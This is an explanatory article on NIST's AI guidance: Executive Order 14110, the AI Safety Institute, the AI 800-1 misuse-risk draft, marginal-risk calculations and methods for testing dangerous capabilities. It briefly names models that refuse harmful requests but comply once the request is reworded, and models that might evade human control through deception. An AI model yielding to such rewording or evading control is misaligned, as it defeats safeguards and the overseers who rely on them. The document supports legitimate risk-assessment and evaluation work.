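# NIST guidance on misuse of foundation models, attacks on machine learning and secure AI development

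## The executive order, the institute and the July 2024 documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials to laboratories and writes technical guidance on computer security, but it does not regulate. In recent years it has extended this work to the security of artificial intelligence, publishing documents and one piece of software that address four problems: how the developer of a powerful model can keep people from using it to do harm, how attackers make machine-learning systems fail, how to build AI software with fewer weaknesses, and how to test a model under attack. Much of this work responded to a presidential order of October 2023, which the next president revoked less than fifteen months later.

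All of this guidance is voluntary. A company that ignores it breaks no rule, and NIST cannot impose fines. *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2024), described the documents as something for companies "to consider when deploying the technology". The guidance can still become binding if a buyer writes it into a contract, or if a legislature or another agency makes it compulsory.

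NIST staff post an initial public draft and take comments from anyone by email until a deadline. They then revise it and issue either a second public draft or a final version. The document's number shows its stage, so "NIST AI 800-1 2pd" is the second public draft of the guidance on misuse. NIST has adopted the text of a final version, but no one is required to follow it, and NIST can still issue a new edition later. Three of the documents from 2024 went from draft to final in 88 days, while the misuse guidance has been a draft since July 2024. NIST still uses this process for new documents. As of December 2026, it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the improvement in people's performance when they have an AI system's help.

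The documents accompany an older and more general text, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published as AI 100-1 in January 2023. It offers a method to any organization that builds or uses AI, whatever the product, and it sorts the work into four functions. Under "Govern", the organization sets policies and decides who answers for what. Under "Map", it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. "Measure" covers testing for those risks and tracking them, and "Manage" covers deciding which ones to act on, and acting. The framework is deliberately general. A developer who wants to know how to check training data for tampering, or how to tell whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon, needs something more specific, and the later documents are meant to supply it. The framework itself remains in place: NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017),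 a topic page that the agency last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists it. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that NIST's documents of late 2026 use where earlier ones had "AI".)

### What the order required of NIST

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 100 requirements for those agencies in the order. Section 4.1(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains the requirements that led to NIST's documents. In it, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST and coordinating with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, to complete a set of tasks within 270 days. In a statement from NIST (2023) that day, Laurie Locascio, then its director, promised "meaningful evaluation guidelines, testing environments,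 and information resources".

Two of the tasks were to write companions to existing NIST documents. The first was a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. NIST published it as the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). The second was a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's list of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. NIST published this companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), as SP 800-218A, and its abstract quotes the tasking. Both documents closely match the requests.

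AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, matches the order's next task less closely. Biden asked for guidelines that would enable developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", to conduct red-teaming, in which people or programs test a system by playing the attacker. As part of this, NIST had to develop or coordinate guidelines for assessing and managing the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of such models. A notice in the Federal Register, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, presents AI 800-1 as the response to both requests. But AI 800-1 covers only deliberate harm done with a model, and its second draft explicitly excludes accidental harm, so it addresses only part of what the order called safety. It also goes beyond the request for red-teaming guidelines, because it includes red-teaming as one step in a longer procedure for managing risk.

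Biden also asked NIST, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, to help make testing environments such as testbeds available. The order's definition of a testbed covers any "facility or mechanism" for rigorous and repeatable testing. NIST responded with Dioptra, a software package that anyone can download. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* links Dioptra to this request by section number.

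In section 4.1(a), Biden also wanted NIST to start work on benchmarks and advice for testing and auditing what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. None of the July 2024 products is an obvious match for this item. The closest thing in NIST's announcements is a measurement program that the agency opened in April 2024, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*.

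The guidance was voluntary, but the order linked it to mandatory duties. Under section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-team testing they had done on four subjects, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. A NIST red-teaming method would therefore in effect have set the content of a compulsory report. Section 4.3 set out a similar plan for critical infrastructure. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, and other officials then had to take steps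 to make those guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. These plans lost their basis when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the guidance could still be used because it had never depended on legal force.

### The institute and the July 2024 package

The order addressed NIST's director and did not create a new body for the work. Within days, the U.S. government announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), a unit inside NIST, at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023. According to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, its initial budget was $10 million, and more than 280 organizations had joined its consortium by December 2024. The administration wanted to spend more, and its budget for fiscal year 2025, as the Future of Life Institute summarized it, included an increase of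 $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, part of it for the institute. AISI wrote AI 800-1, and other parts of NIST were responsible for the remaining documents. The unit has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The 270-day deadline, counted from the order's signing on 30 October 2023, fell on 26 July 2024, and the Department of Commerce published its package that day. NIST's announcement lists five products, while NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four publications. The difference is Dioptra, which is software.

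Three of the publications were final versions of drafts that NIST had issued on 29 April, two days after the order's 180-day mark. A fourth draft, on synthetic content, was issued at the same time but was not in the July package.

AI 600-1 is the broadest of the documents. It centers on 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including easier cyberattacks, the production of disinformation and hate speech, and "confabulation", where a model presents false statements as fact. For each risk, NIST provides a table of actions keyed to the AI RMF. There are just over 200 actions in all, and organizations can pick those that suit their goals.

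SP 800-218A is for people who build or buy AI software. It extends the SSDF to the development of models, and one of its main concerns is malicious training data: it recommends analyzing the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. ("Poisoning" means planting data that will make the trained model misbehave.)

AI 100-5, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, proposes that the United States work with other countries on shared AI standards and that a wider range of specialists from many countries help write them. It is a diplomatic and organizational plan, with nothing a developer could apply to a model.

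The other two products were new that day. AISI published AI 800-1 as an initial public draft, with comments due by 9 September 2024. The draft describes seven approaches to preventing people from misusing models, for example to develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Dioptra lets users run various attacks on a model and measure how much worse it performs. NIST suggested that government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses could use it to check developers' claims about their systems.

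NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is not in the package because it did not come out of the order. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, was already reviewing comments on an early draft of such a taxonomy in December 2020. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2023), the initial draft of the present series, AI 100-2, is dated 8 March 2023, more than seven months before Biden signed the order. The first full edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), appeared in January 2024, and NIST finalized a revised edition in 2025. A draft of a successor, SP 2400-102, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), followed in November 2026. NIST (2026) describes it as concentrating on attacks on agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to NIST's *AI Congressional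 Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the agency also does AI work under acts of Congress and in response to requests from industry and researchers. The taxonomy had never relied on Executive Order 14110 for its mandate, so revoking the order did not remove that mandate.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

AI 800-1 and the order's reporting duties both depend on the term "dual-use foundation model". In its press release NIST explained "dual-use" loosely, as the potential for both benefit and harm, which would fit almost any technology. Section 3(k) of the order is much narrower. A model has to meet five conditions:

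- Its developer trained it on broad data, as opposed to, say, medical scans alone.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learned by predicting missing parts of its own training data instead of learning from labels that people had attached.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

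The last condition matters most, and the order gives three examples of it. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in many kinds of target. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation. The list begins with "such as", so other dangers can count too. For AI 800-1, AISI later wrote detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on evasion of control, which need not involve a malicious user.

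Under the phrase about easy modification, a developer cannot clear a model by showing that the released version does badly at dangerous tasks if a little further training would change that. But the order sets no number or test for "high levels of performance" or "serious risk", so somebody has to judge each model, which is hard to do before the model exists.

The parameter count, seemingly the only firm threshold in the order's definition, is a weak guide to what a model can do. In the second draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that performance can improve with more parameters, more or better training data, or more computing power for building or running the model. Two models of the same size can therefore differ widely in ability, and a smaller one with better data may outperform a larger one. The institute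 called measures like parameter count useful rules of thumb in some cases, but with "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk. It added that many smaller models built for a single field can also do harm in the wrong hands. A small model specialized in biology could be dangerous and still fall outside the order's definition because it is too small and too narrow.

Elsewhere in the order, Biden set thresholds based on training computation instead of parameter count. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The thousandfold lower limit for biological models suggests that the drafters knew size was a poor proxy for risk in that field. An ordinary language model could also meet the parameter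 threshold without meeting the computation threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, around one-eightieth of the amount that triggered a report.

The order's definition explicitly includes models whose providers have added safeguards, meaning technical measures that make misuse harder. This is sensible because a safeguard restricts access to a dangerous ability without removing it, and restrictions can fail. AISI described current safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle", and gave the example of models that have learned to refuse harmful requests but comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. If the definition had excluded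 models with safeguards, a developer could also have avoided the reporting duties by adding a filter, and the government would not have received reports on the models whose filters most needed checking.

### A second mandate, and where the documents stand

On 24 October 2024, before AISI published its second draft of AI 800-1, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. Section 3.3(e)(ii), as AISI quoted it in that draft, tasks the institute by name with issuing guidance for developers on how to "test, evaluate, and manage risks" from dual-use foundation models. The executive order had given the equivalent task to NIST's director. AISI cited the memorandum, the order and the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that no president can revoke, as grounds for the second draft. It published the draft in January 2025, the month the order was revoked, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing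 Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. No final version has been published.

| Document | Purpose | Audience | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Apply the AI RMF to generative AI | Organizations that use the AI RMF | Final, July 2024 |
| SP 800-218A | Extend the SSDF to AI models | Producers of models and AI systems, and buyers of those systems | Final, July 2024 |
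| AI 100-5 | Plan international work on AI standards | US participants in standards work | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Manage the risk of deliberate misuse | Mainly the initial developers of foundation models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| Dioptra | Measure how attacks degrade a model | Developers, customers, agencies, smaller businesses | Free open-source software, released July 2024 |
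| AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Classify and name attacks and defenses | People who design, build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Final; NIST now calls the series "historical" |
| SP 2400-102 | Succeed AI 100-2, with a focus on agents | Same as for AI 100-2 | Initial public draft; comments due 18 December 2026 |

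## Estimating misuse risk before a model is trained

The fullest version of the misuse guidance is the second public draft of AI 800-1, from January 2025. AISI organized it around seven objectives for the developer of a foundation model:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk that comes with releasing the model.
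5. Mitigate the risk before release.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

A developer starts on the first two before it has a model to test, so this early work consists mostly of forecasting and planning.

The objectives break down into 20 practices, which are suggested ways of reaching them, such as "Create threat profiles". Each practice comes with recommendations on how to do it well and a list of documentation that could show whether the developer carried it out and how well it worked. AISI presents the practices as examples, so a developer may reach an objective another way and can then document why its method works at least as well. AISI also acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science.

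AISI wrote mainly for a model's initial developer, the organization that first trains it. That organization knows the most about the model's design and abilities, can act earliest, and initially decides how to make the model available. The draft also has a paragraph of advice for each of eight other groups, from cloud providers to members of the public.

### Forecasting from models already in use

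Because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, the first practice calls for finding proxy models, which are models already in use whose abilities are likely to resemble those of the planned one. AISI recommends starting with widely used models that researchers have studied closely. The developer collects information on how often people misuse these proxies, how much they help with harmful or dual-use tasks in the real world, and how well their safeguards work.

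Less similar models can also be informative. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the planned model probably will as well, and AISI advises the developer to prioritize measuring that risk. If a much stronger model fails at a dangerous task, the planned model will probably fail at it too.

The developer then adjusts for known differences between the proxy and the planned model, including the resources it will put into the new model, and estimates how uncertain the forecast is. The uncertainty grows with the gap between the two models and with any weaknesses in the proxy's testing. If the forecast shows that the model might need stronger protection, AISI suggests testing more often during training and expanding the planned protections. It also suggests letting experts experiment with checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) to look for kinds of misuse that the developer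 had not thought of.

This method works better for a developer that is catching up with its rivals than for the one in the lead. A company training the most capable model in the world has only weaker proxies to learn from, and AISI describes the relevant abilities as "difficult to predict". It recommends extra caution but offers no better way to predict them. But if the developer waits for a finished model before estimating the risk, it will already have spent the money, and the weights will exist for someone to steal. If a developer relies on keeping a model confidential, AISI advises building the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. Following that advice requires an early estimate of what a thief would gain.

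### Threat profiles

Before training, the developer also writes a list of threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and what the harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example that fits this format. Moderately resourced criminal groups attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups have to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and send messages that trick employees into letting it in. A model could reduce the time and expertise needed at each step. Attacks would then become more frequent and more successful, and the companies would lose more money.

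AISI asks for the whole chain because a model often helps with only part of it. Many serious harms also require physical equipment, a way to distribute something, or complicated real-world work. A developer that looked only at the steps where its model does well would overestimate the danger. One ability can also belong in several profiles, since a criminal organization and a national intelligence service might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities, but with different aims and resources.

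There are too many attackers to profile one by one, so the institute's appendix on cyber misuse recommends grouping them by motivation and sophistication. The developer can then look for bottlenecks, the steps that now limit what each group can do. Some targets bring in too little money to interest a skilled criminal, but might become worthwhile if a model automated most of the attack. The developer can also draw profiles from past attacks. Several of the costliest cyberattacks on record involved worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next, so a worm attack is worth including.

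The developer should record the profiles, how it selected them, and why it considers the coverage adequate. Adequate coverage is hard to demonstrate because no one can tell from the list what its writers failed to imagine. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Even an incomplete list would therefore improve on common practice.

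### Marginal risk

For each profile, the developer next estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. AISI follows the AI RMF in defining risk as a combination of the two, and accepts estimates in words or numbers. The developer should consider how many people might want to cause the harm, and how motivated and capable they are. It should also consider existing obstacles, such as controls on physical materials, and how well society could defend itself.

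The figure that matters in the end is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

AISI limits the whole document to this additional or novel risk. NIST listed the stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the main updates in the second draft. The institute reasons that malicious actors may already have tools that serve them better than a foundation model would. If so, withholding the model prevents little harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits.

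*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can confidently estimate their probability. But an evaluator can often compare two situations without knowing either probability exactly. The approach has precedents outside AI. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art.

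Developers have accepted the idea of comparing a model's risks with those of existing tools more readily than they have applied it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, reports that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. It also cautions that a comparison at the time of release does not show how much harm the model could cause later.

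### Three factors for chemical and biological misuse

In an appendix, AISI adapts the procedure to chemical and biological misuse, where attacks are rare but could be extremely severe. The developer describes broad types of actor, from states to a lone person with little expertise, and the barriers each would face. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties. Operational barriers include the need for money, equipment and facilities. Motivational barriers are reasons not to try, such as fear of discovery or the belief that the task is too hard. If a model lowers the technical barriers but not the operational ones, the added danger may be small.

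AISI then proposes three factors for choosing which scenarios to assess in detail:

- *Severity* is the size and reach of the harm if the actor succeeds, including harm to health, the environment, the economy and national security.
- *Counterfactual effect* is the marginal risk, and it differs between actors. A model adds little to the danger from people who would probably succeed without it.
- *Likelihood of overcoming barriers* is the chance that models will develop abilities that get an actor past a particular barrier within the period under study. AISI expects models to help more readily with technical barriers than with operational ones.

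The appendix has no formula for combining the three, and AISI suggests only that developers document how they weighted them. For example, a scenario may rank high on severity because it would be catastrophic, but low on counterfactual effect because the people able to carry it out would gain little from the model. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to study it further.

AISI considers detailed profiles necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious actors can do in these fields. For other models, comparing them with proxy models or using an existing framework will usually be enough.

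### Calculating the added risk from cyberattacks

Ordinary cyberattacks are so common that a developer can start from data on actual losses. Multiplying likelihood by impact works for a single large event, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of each of thousands of small ones. AISI suggests that the developer instead estimate what a category of cybercrime costs now, including direct losses, indirect losses such as revenue lost while systems are down, and the cost of defenses. This total is the baseline risk, and the developer then estimates how much the model would raise it. Some harms, such as damage to national security, are hard to express in dollars and may need another measure.

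AISI distinguishes three ways a model could increase misuse risk. *Automation* lets the same attackers carry out more attacks, because the model takes over slow work such as gathering public information about a target. *Attainment* raises the share of attacks that succeed, for example by giving attackers more sophisticated techniques. *Accessibility* increases the number of people who can carry out an attack, for example when a model coaches a beginner through each phase.

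In the institute's example of automation, a model completely takes over a task that takes up 20% of attackers' time on an operation. Each operation then takes 80% as long as before, so an attacker can carry out 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many in the same time. If nothing else changes, the harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is 0.25 of the baseline.

Automating a task that takes up a share *f* of attackers' time multiplies the number of attacks by 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work therefore doubles the number of attacks, and automating 90% of it multiplies the number by ten. The calculation assumes perfect efficiency. If a task took up 20% of the time and attackers spent half of the saved time checking the model's output, they would save only 10% of the total, and the number of attacks would rise by about 11%.

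To illustrate how the effects combine, suppose that 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000.

| Invented scenario | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Success rate | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | $50 million |
| Automation | 1,000 | 12.5 | 5% | $62.5 million |
| Automation and attainment | 1,000 | 12.5 | 6% | $75 million |
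| Automation, attainment and accessibility | 1,100 | 12.5 | 6% | $82.5 million |

Automation and attainment together create a marginal risk of $25 million. Automation alone would add $12.5 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $10 million. The remaining $2.5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. A developer that assessed each ability separately and added the results would leave out this $2.5 million.

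AISI warns that real effects are unlikely to be linear. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the average one so far. If only 3% of the 2,500 extra attempts in the automation scenario succeeded, the harm would reach $57.5 million instead of $62.5 million. A linear estimate can also be too low, because cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. With 10% more attackers, the harm in the automation scenario would be $68.75 million. The new attackers in the last scenario might also be less skilled than the existing ones. If they succeeded 2% of the time, they would add $2.5 million in harm, a third of what the table implies.

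The institute asks developers to correct for such effects, or at least to work out their direction. It acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how best to model this kind of risk. The arithmetic is still useful because it separates the assumptions. A critic who doubts the success rate can replace that figure and see how much the estimate changes, which is not possible with a bare rating of "moderate".

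### Rare attacks and thin data

For rare, very damaging attacks, the cyber appendix has a simpler formula that multiplies the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. If a hypothetical attack would cost $10 billion and a model raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the marginal risk is $10 million a year. The increase is hard to estimate because no historical record is long enough to distinguish an average of one attack every 1,000 years from one every 500. If one expert put the increase at 0.01 percentage points and another at a full point, their estimates of the marginal risk would be $1 million and $100 million a year.

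AISI acknowledges that limited historical data make it hard to estimate even the baseline for chemical and biological attacks. It recommends structured ways of gathering expert opinion, such as the Delphi method, in which specialists give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It also wants companies to work with the government, because the government has sensitive information about actors and past incidents and the companies know more about their models.

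Expert judgment only partly solves the problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have done little to establish when expert judgment is appropriate for frontier AI and what its limits are. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. AISI would respond that developers have to make decisions even when the data are poor. Others can correct a rough estimate if its assumptions are written down, so the institute recommends recording where experts disagree and later comparing predictions for proxy models with what happened. That comparison will help most with common kinds of misuse. It will help less with an attack that has never occurred, because many years without one would be consistent with almost any of the estimates.

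### A baseline that moves

AISI tells developers to account for the tools that attackers already have, and it explicitly includes existing models. The baseline therefore shifts each time a company releases a more capable model. Suppose, in the invented example, that five models come out in succession and each raises the yearly harm by 10% over the level before its release. The yearly harm would grow from $50 million to $50 million × 1.1⁵, or about $80.5 million, even though each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 10%.

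*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Williams and colleagues reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model may look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable, which they call the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster decline, in which one careless company lowers the standard and its competitors follow.

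Some companies include a version of this comparison in their own rules. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

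If a developer weakens its safeguards to match a rival's, misuse risk stays the same only if malicious users know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. AISI does not recommend matching a rival's weaker safeguards, but including the rival's model in the baseline makes doing so easier to argue for.

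Another objection is moral. In *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer agrees that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone putting everyone's lives at risk. The writer also considers the practice anti-cooperative, because developers should coordinate to avoid building unacceptably dangerous systems.

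The argument for using a current baseline is that a developer controls only its own model. If equally useful tools are already available, withholding another will not remove them. This is a good argument about a single release, but it does not address how risk accumulates across releases, because none of the recommendations for this practice includes adding up the increases.

A fixed baseline would show the total increase in risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates what the risk would be without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, then adds the models' contribution. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have already used non-AI baselines for nine models of cybersecurity risk. Such baselines become harder to estimate as more of the available data come from attackers who use AI. A developer could report both comparisons,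 using the fixed baseline to show how far the overall danger has grown and the other to help decide whether to release this particular model. AISI's list of records to keep for this practice does not include the choice of baseline.

### Planning, and how much risk to accept

Under Objective 2, the developer uses its estimates to make a plan, first matching each ability it expects the model to have with mitigations, or measures that reduce the risk. For a model likely to be good at finding software flaws, it might plan to give trusted defenders access before anyone else. AISI recommends weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, setting out evidence that the measures will be adequate, and revising the choice as threat profiles change or real use provides new information.

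The second part is an organizational plan covering staff, money and time. The developer sets out how it will secure the model, what research its safeguards still need, what tests it will run before release, how it will decide on release, and how it will watch for misuse afterwards. It should also write down concrete steps to take if later measurements show that the mitigations are not good enough. Planning before training is useful because a company that discovers shortly before a launch that its safeguards need months more work will be under pressure to release the model anyway.

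The plan depends on how much risk the developer is willing to accept, which AISI leaves to the developer. It refers to "organizational risk tolerances, which may reflect legal and regulatory obligations", and allows the tolerance to change, for instance when the expected benefits increase. Two companies could therefore both estimate $25 million in added harm, reach opposite decisions, and still be following the guidance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the thresholds in existing industry frameworks do differ. The company also collects much of the benefit from a release, while people outside it may bear most of the harm.

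AISI made this choice partly because NIST could not have enforced a limit. Established risk-management standards also have each organization set its own criteria in advance, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. Estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a common numerical limit would mean little unless everyone also agreed on how to calculate the risk. As a partial check, AISI asks developers to document, for each release decision, why they concluded that the risk was within their tolerance. Outsiders can examine that reasoning only if the developer shares it.

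## Measuring what a model adds to an attacker's ability

Once training is under way, a developer can start replacing its forecasts with measurements. Objective 4 of AI 800-1 covers this stage with two practices, testing how well the model performs tasks connected with its threat profiles and having people attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold. AISI recommends testing during and after training, and again when the model becomes part of a larger product, where extra tools may make it more capable.

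No test measures misuse risk directly. Developers can't stage a real attack to see how much harm a model enables, and AISI notes that even a realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical to run. A developer may also lack an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge. Developers therefore use indirect tests and infer the risk from the results. AISI wants them to document this reasoning, including its weak points, and to describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

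### Five ways to describe a test

Appendix C of the draft classifies tests by five characteristics.

| Characteristic | Options |
|---|---|
| Environment | Written questions; questions plus software tools; a computer system; conversation with people; physical equipment; a simulation |
| Grading | Comparison with a known answer; judgment against a rubric; a check of whether the model achieved a particular effect |
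| Model's role | Working alone; assisting a person |
| Conclusion | How the model would perform at a real task; how it compares with another model or with people |
| Closeness to misuse | Close match; safe proxy; subtask; task needing similar abilities; simpler task |

In a multiple-choice biology exam, the model answers questions alone and software grades its answers. The exam is cheap to run, but a good score only shows that the model can supply information a malicious user might also need. At the other extreme, novices might carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's advice while researchers check whether it worked. This test costs far more, but its result is much closer to what the developer wants to know.

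People and models often contribute to a task in ways that nobody can neatly separate. A beginner might ask a model for a plan, misunderstand it, make a mistake and then ask the model what went wrong. Testing the model's answers alone would miss this interaction, so AISI considers testing the person and the model together the only directly meaningful measure for such tasks.

The fourth characteristic limits what a developer may conclude. Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software, and their designers make sure they can be solved, so a model's score does not show its success rate against real targets. But if a new model does worse on the puzzles than publicly available models, it is unlikely to be much better than they are at finding real vulnerabilities.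 AISI advises developers to check that reasoning with several independent experts.

A close match is essentially the task the attacker would perform, such as an authorized attempt to break into a working computer system. A safe proxy removes the danger but requires the same abilities. For biology, AISI describes safe proxies as typically more valuable than close matches. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), found this too weak and wanted NIST to tell developers outright not to run close-match tests involving dangerous agents that spread between people, because the tests could cause an accident or leave behind instructions for misuse. It also worried that the guidance might lead to more such experiments if developers felt they had to prove that an alarming answer from a model would work.

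### Cheap tests before expensive ones

AISI recommends starting with automated or other inexpensive tests and running more precise ones only if the early results are worrying or unclear. This order works because a model that cannot find an obvious flaw in ten lines of code almost certainly cannot find a subtle one in an operating system, so the developer can skip the harder test. If the model does find the obvious flaw, the developer still knows very little about how it would do on the operating system.

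Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model could carry out a certain harmful task. A model with that ability would pass an easier test 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous drops to about 0.6% if it fails the test, but rises only to about 15% if it passes. The developer can therefore stop testing if the model fails, but needs a harder test if it passes.

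The method saves less money for the most capable models, because they pass the easy tests. In January 2025, AISI was already writing that, in biology, tasks simpler than the misuse task were often of limited use because leading models matched human experts on them. A company with such a model has to go straight to the expensive tests. Cheap tests can also raise false alarms, since a model that looks dangerous on a benchmark may help an attacker much less under realistic conditions.

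### Getting the model's best performance

A failure is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to make the model succeed. In the invented example, suppose a capable model passes only 70% of the time, instead of 98%, because the prompts are clumsy. A failure would then lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 8%, which hardly justifies running the test.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. Evaluators can rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or build a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and work through many steps. For cyber tests, AISI suggests tuning these methods on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another. Evaluators can also read records of failed attempts to see which tools the model tried to use, then install those tools before the next run. In pilot studies by the American and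 British institutes, models did better at questions about DNA and protein sequences when they could run Python code and specialist software.

The consultancy Booz Allen deliberately left out such help when it ranked eighteen American and Chinese models by their ability to carry out an intrusion. Each model had an attacker's computer and issued commands one at a time. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion, but the ranking no longer held once a cheap piece of software was added. Booz Allen itself warns in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Its comparison was fair under the one condition it tested, but attackers can choose a different one.

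Even careful evaluators have less time with a model than the public will have after release. Thousands of people may experiment with it, and some will find methods that the evaluators missed. AISI asks developers to estimate from evidence how much such methods will improve the model's performance and add this to their assessment. The allowance should be larger for a model that differs greatly from its predecessors, since existing scaffolds may not suit it well. AISI has no method for calculating the allowance and acknowledges that the field needs better methods.

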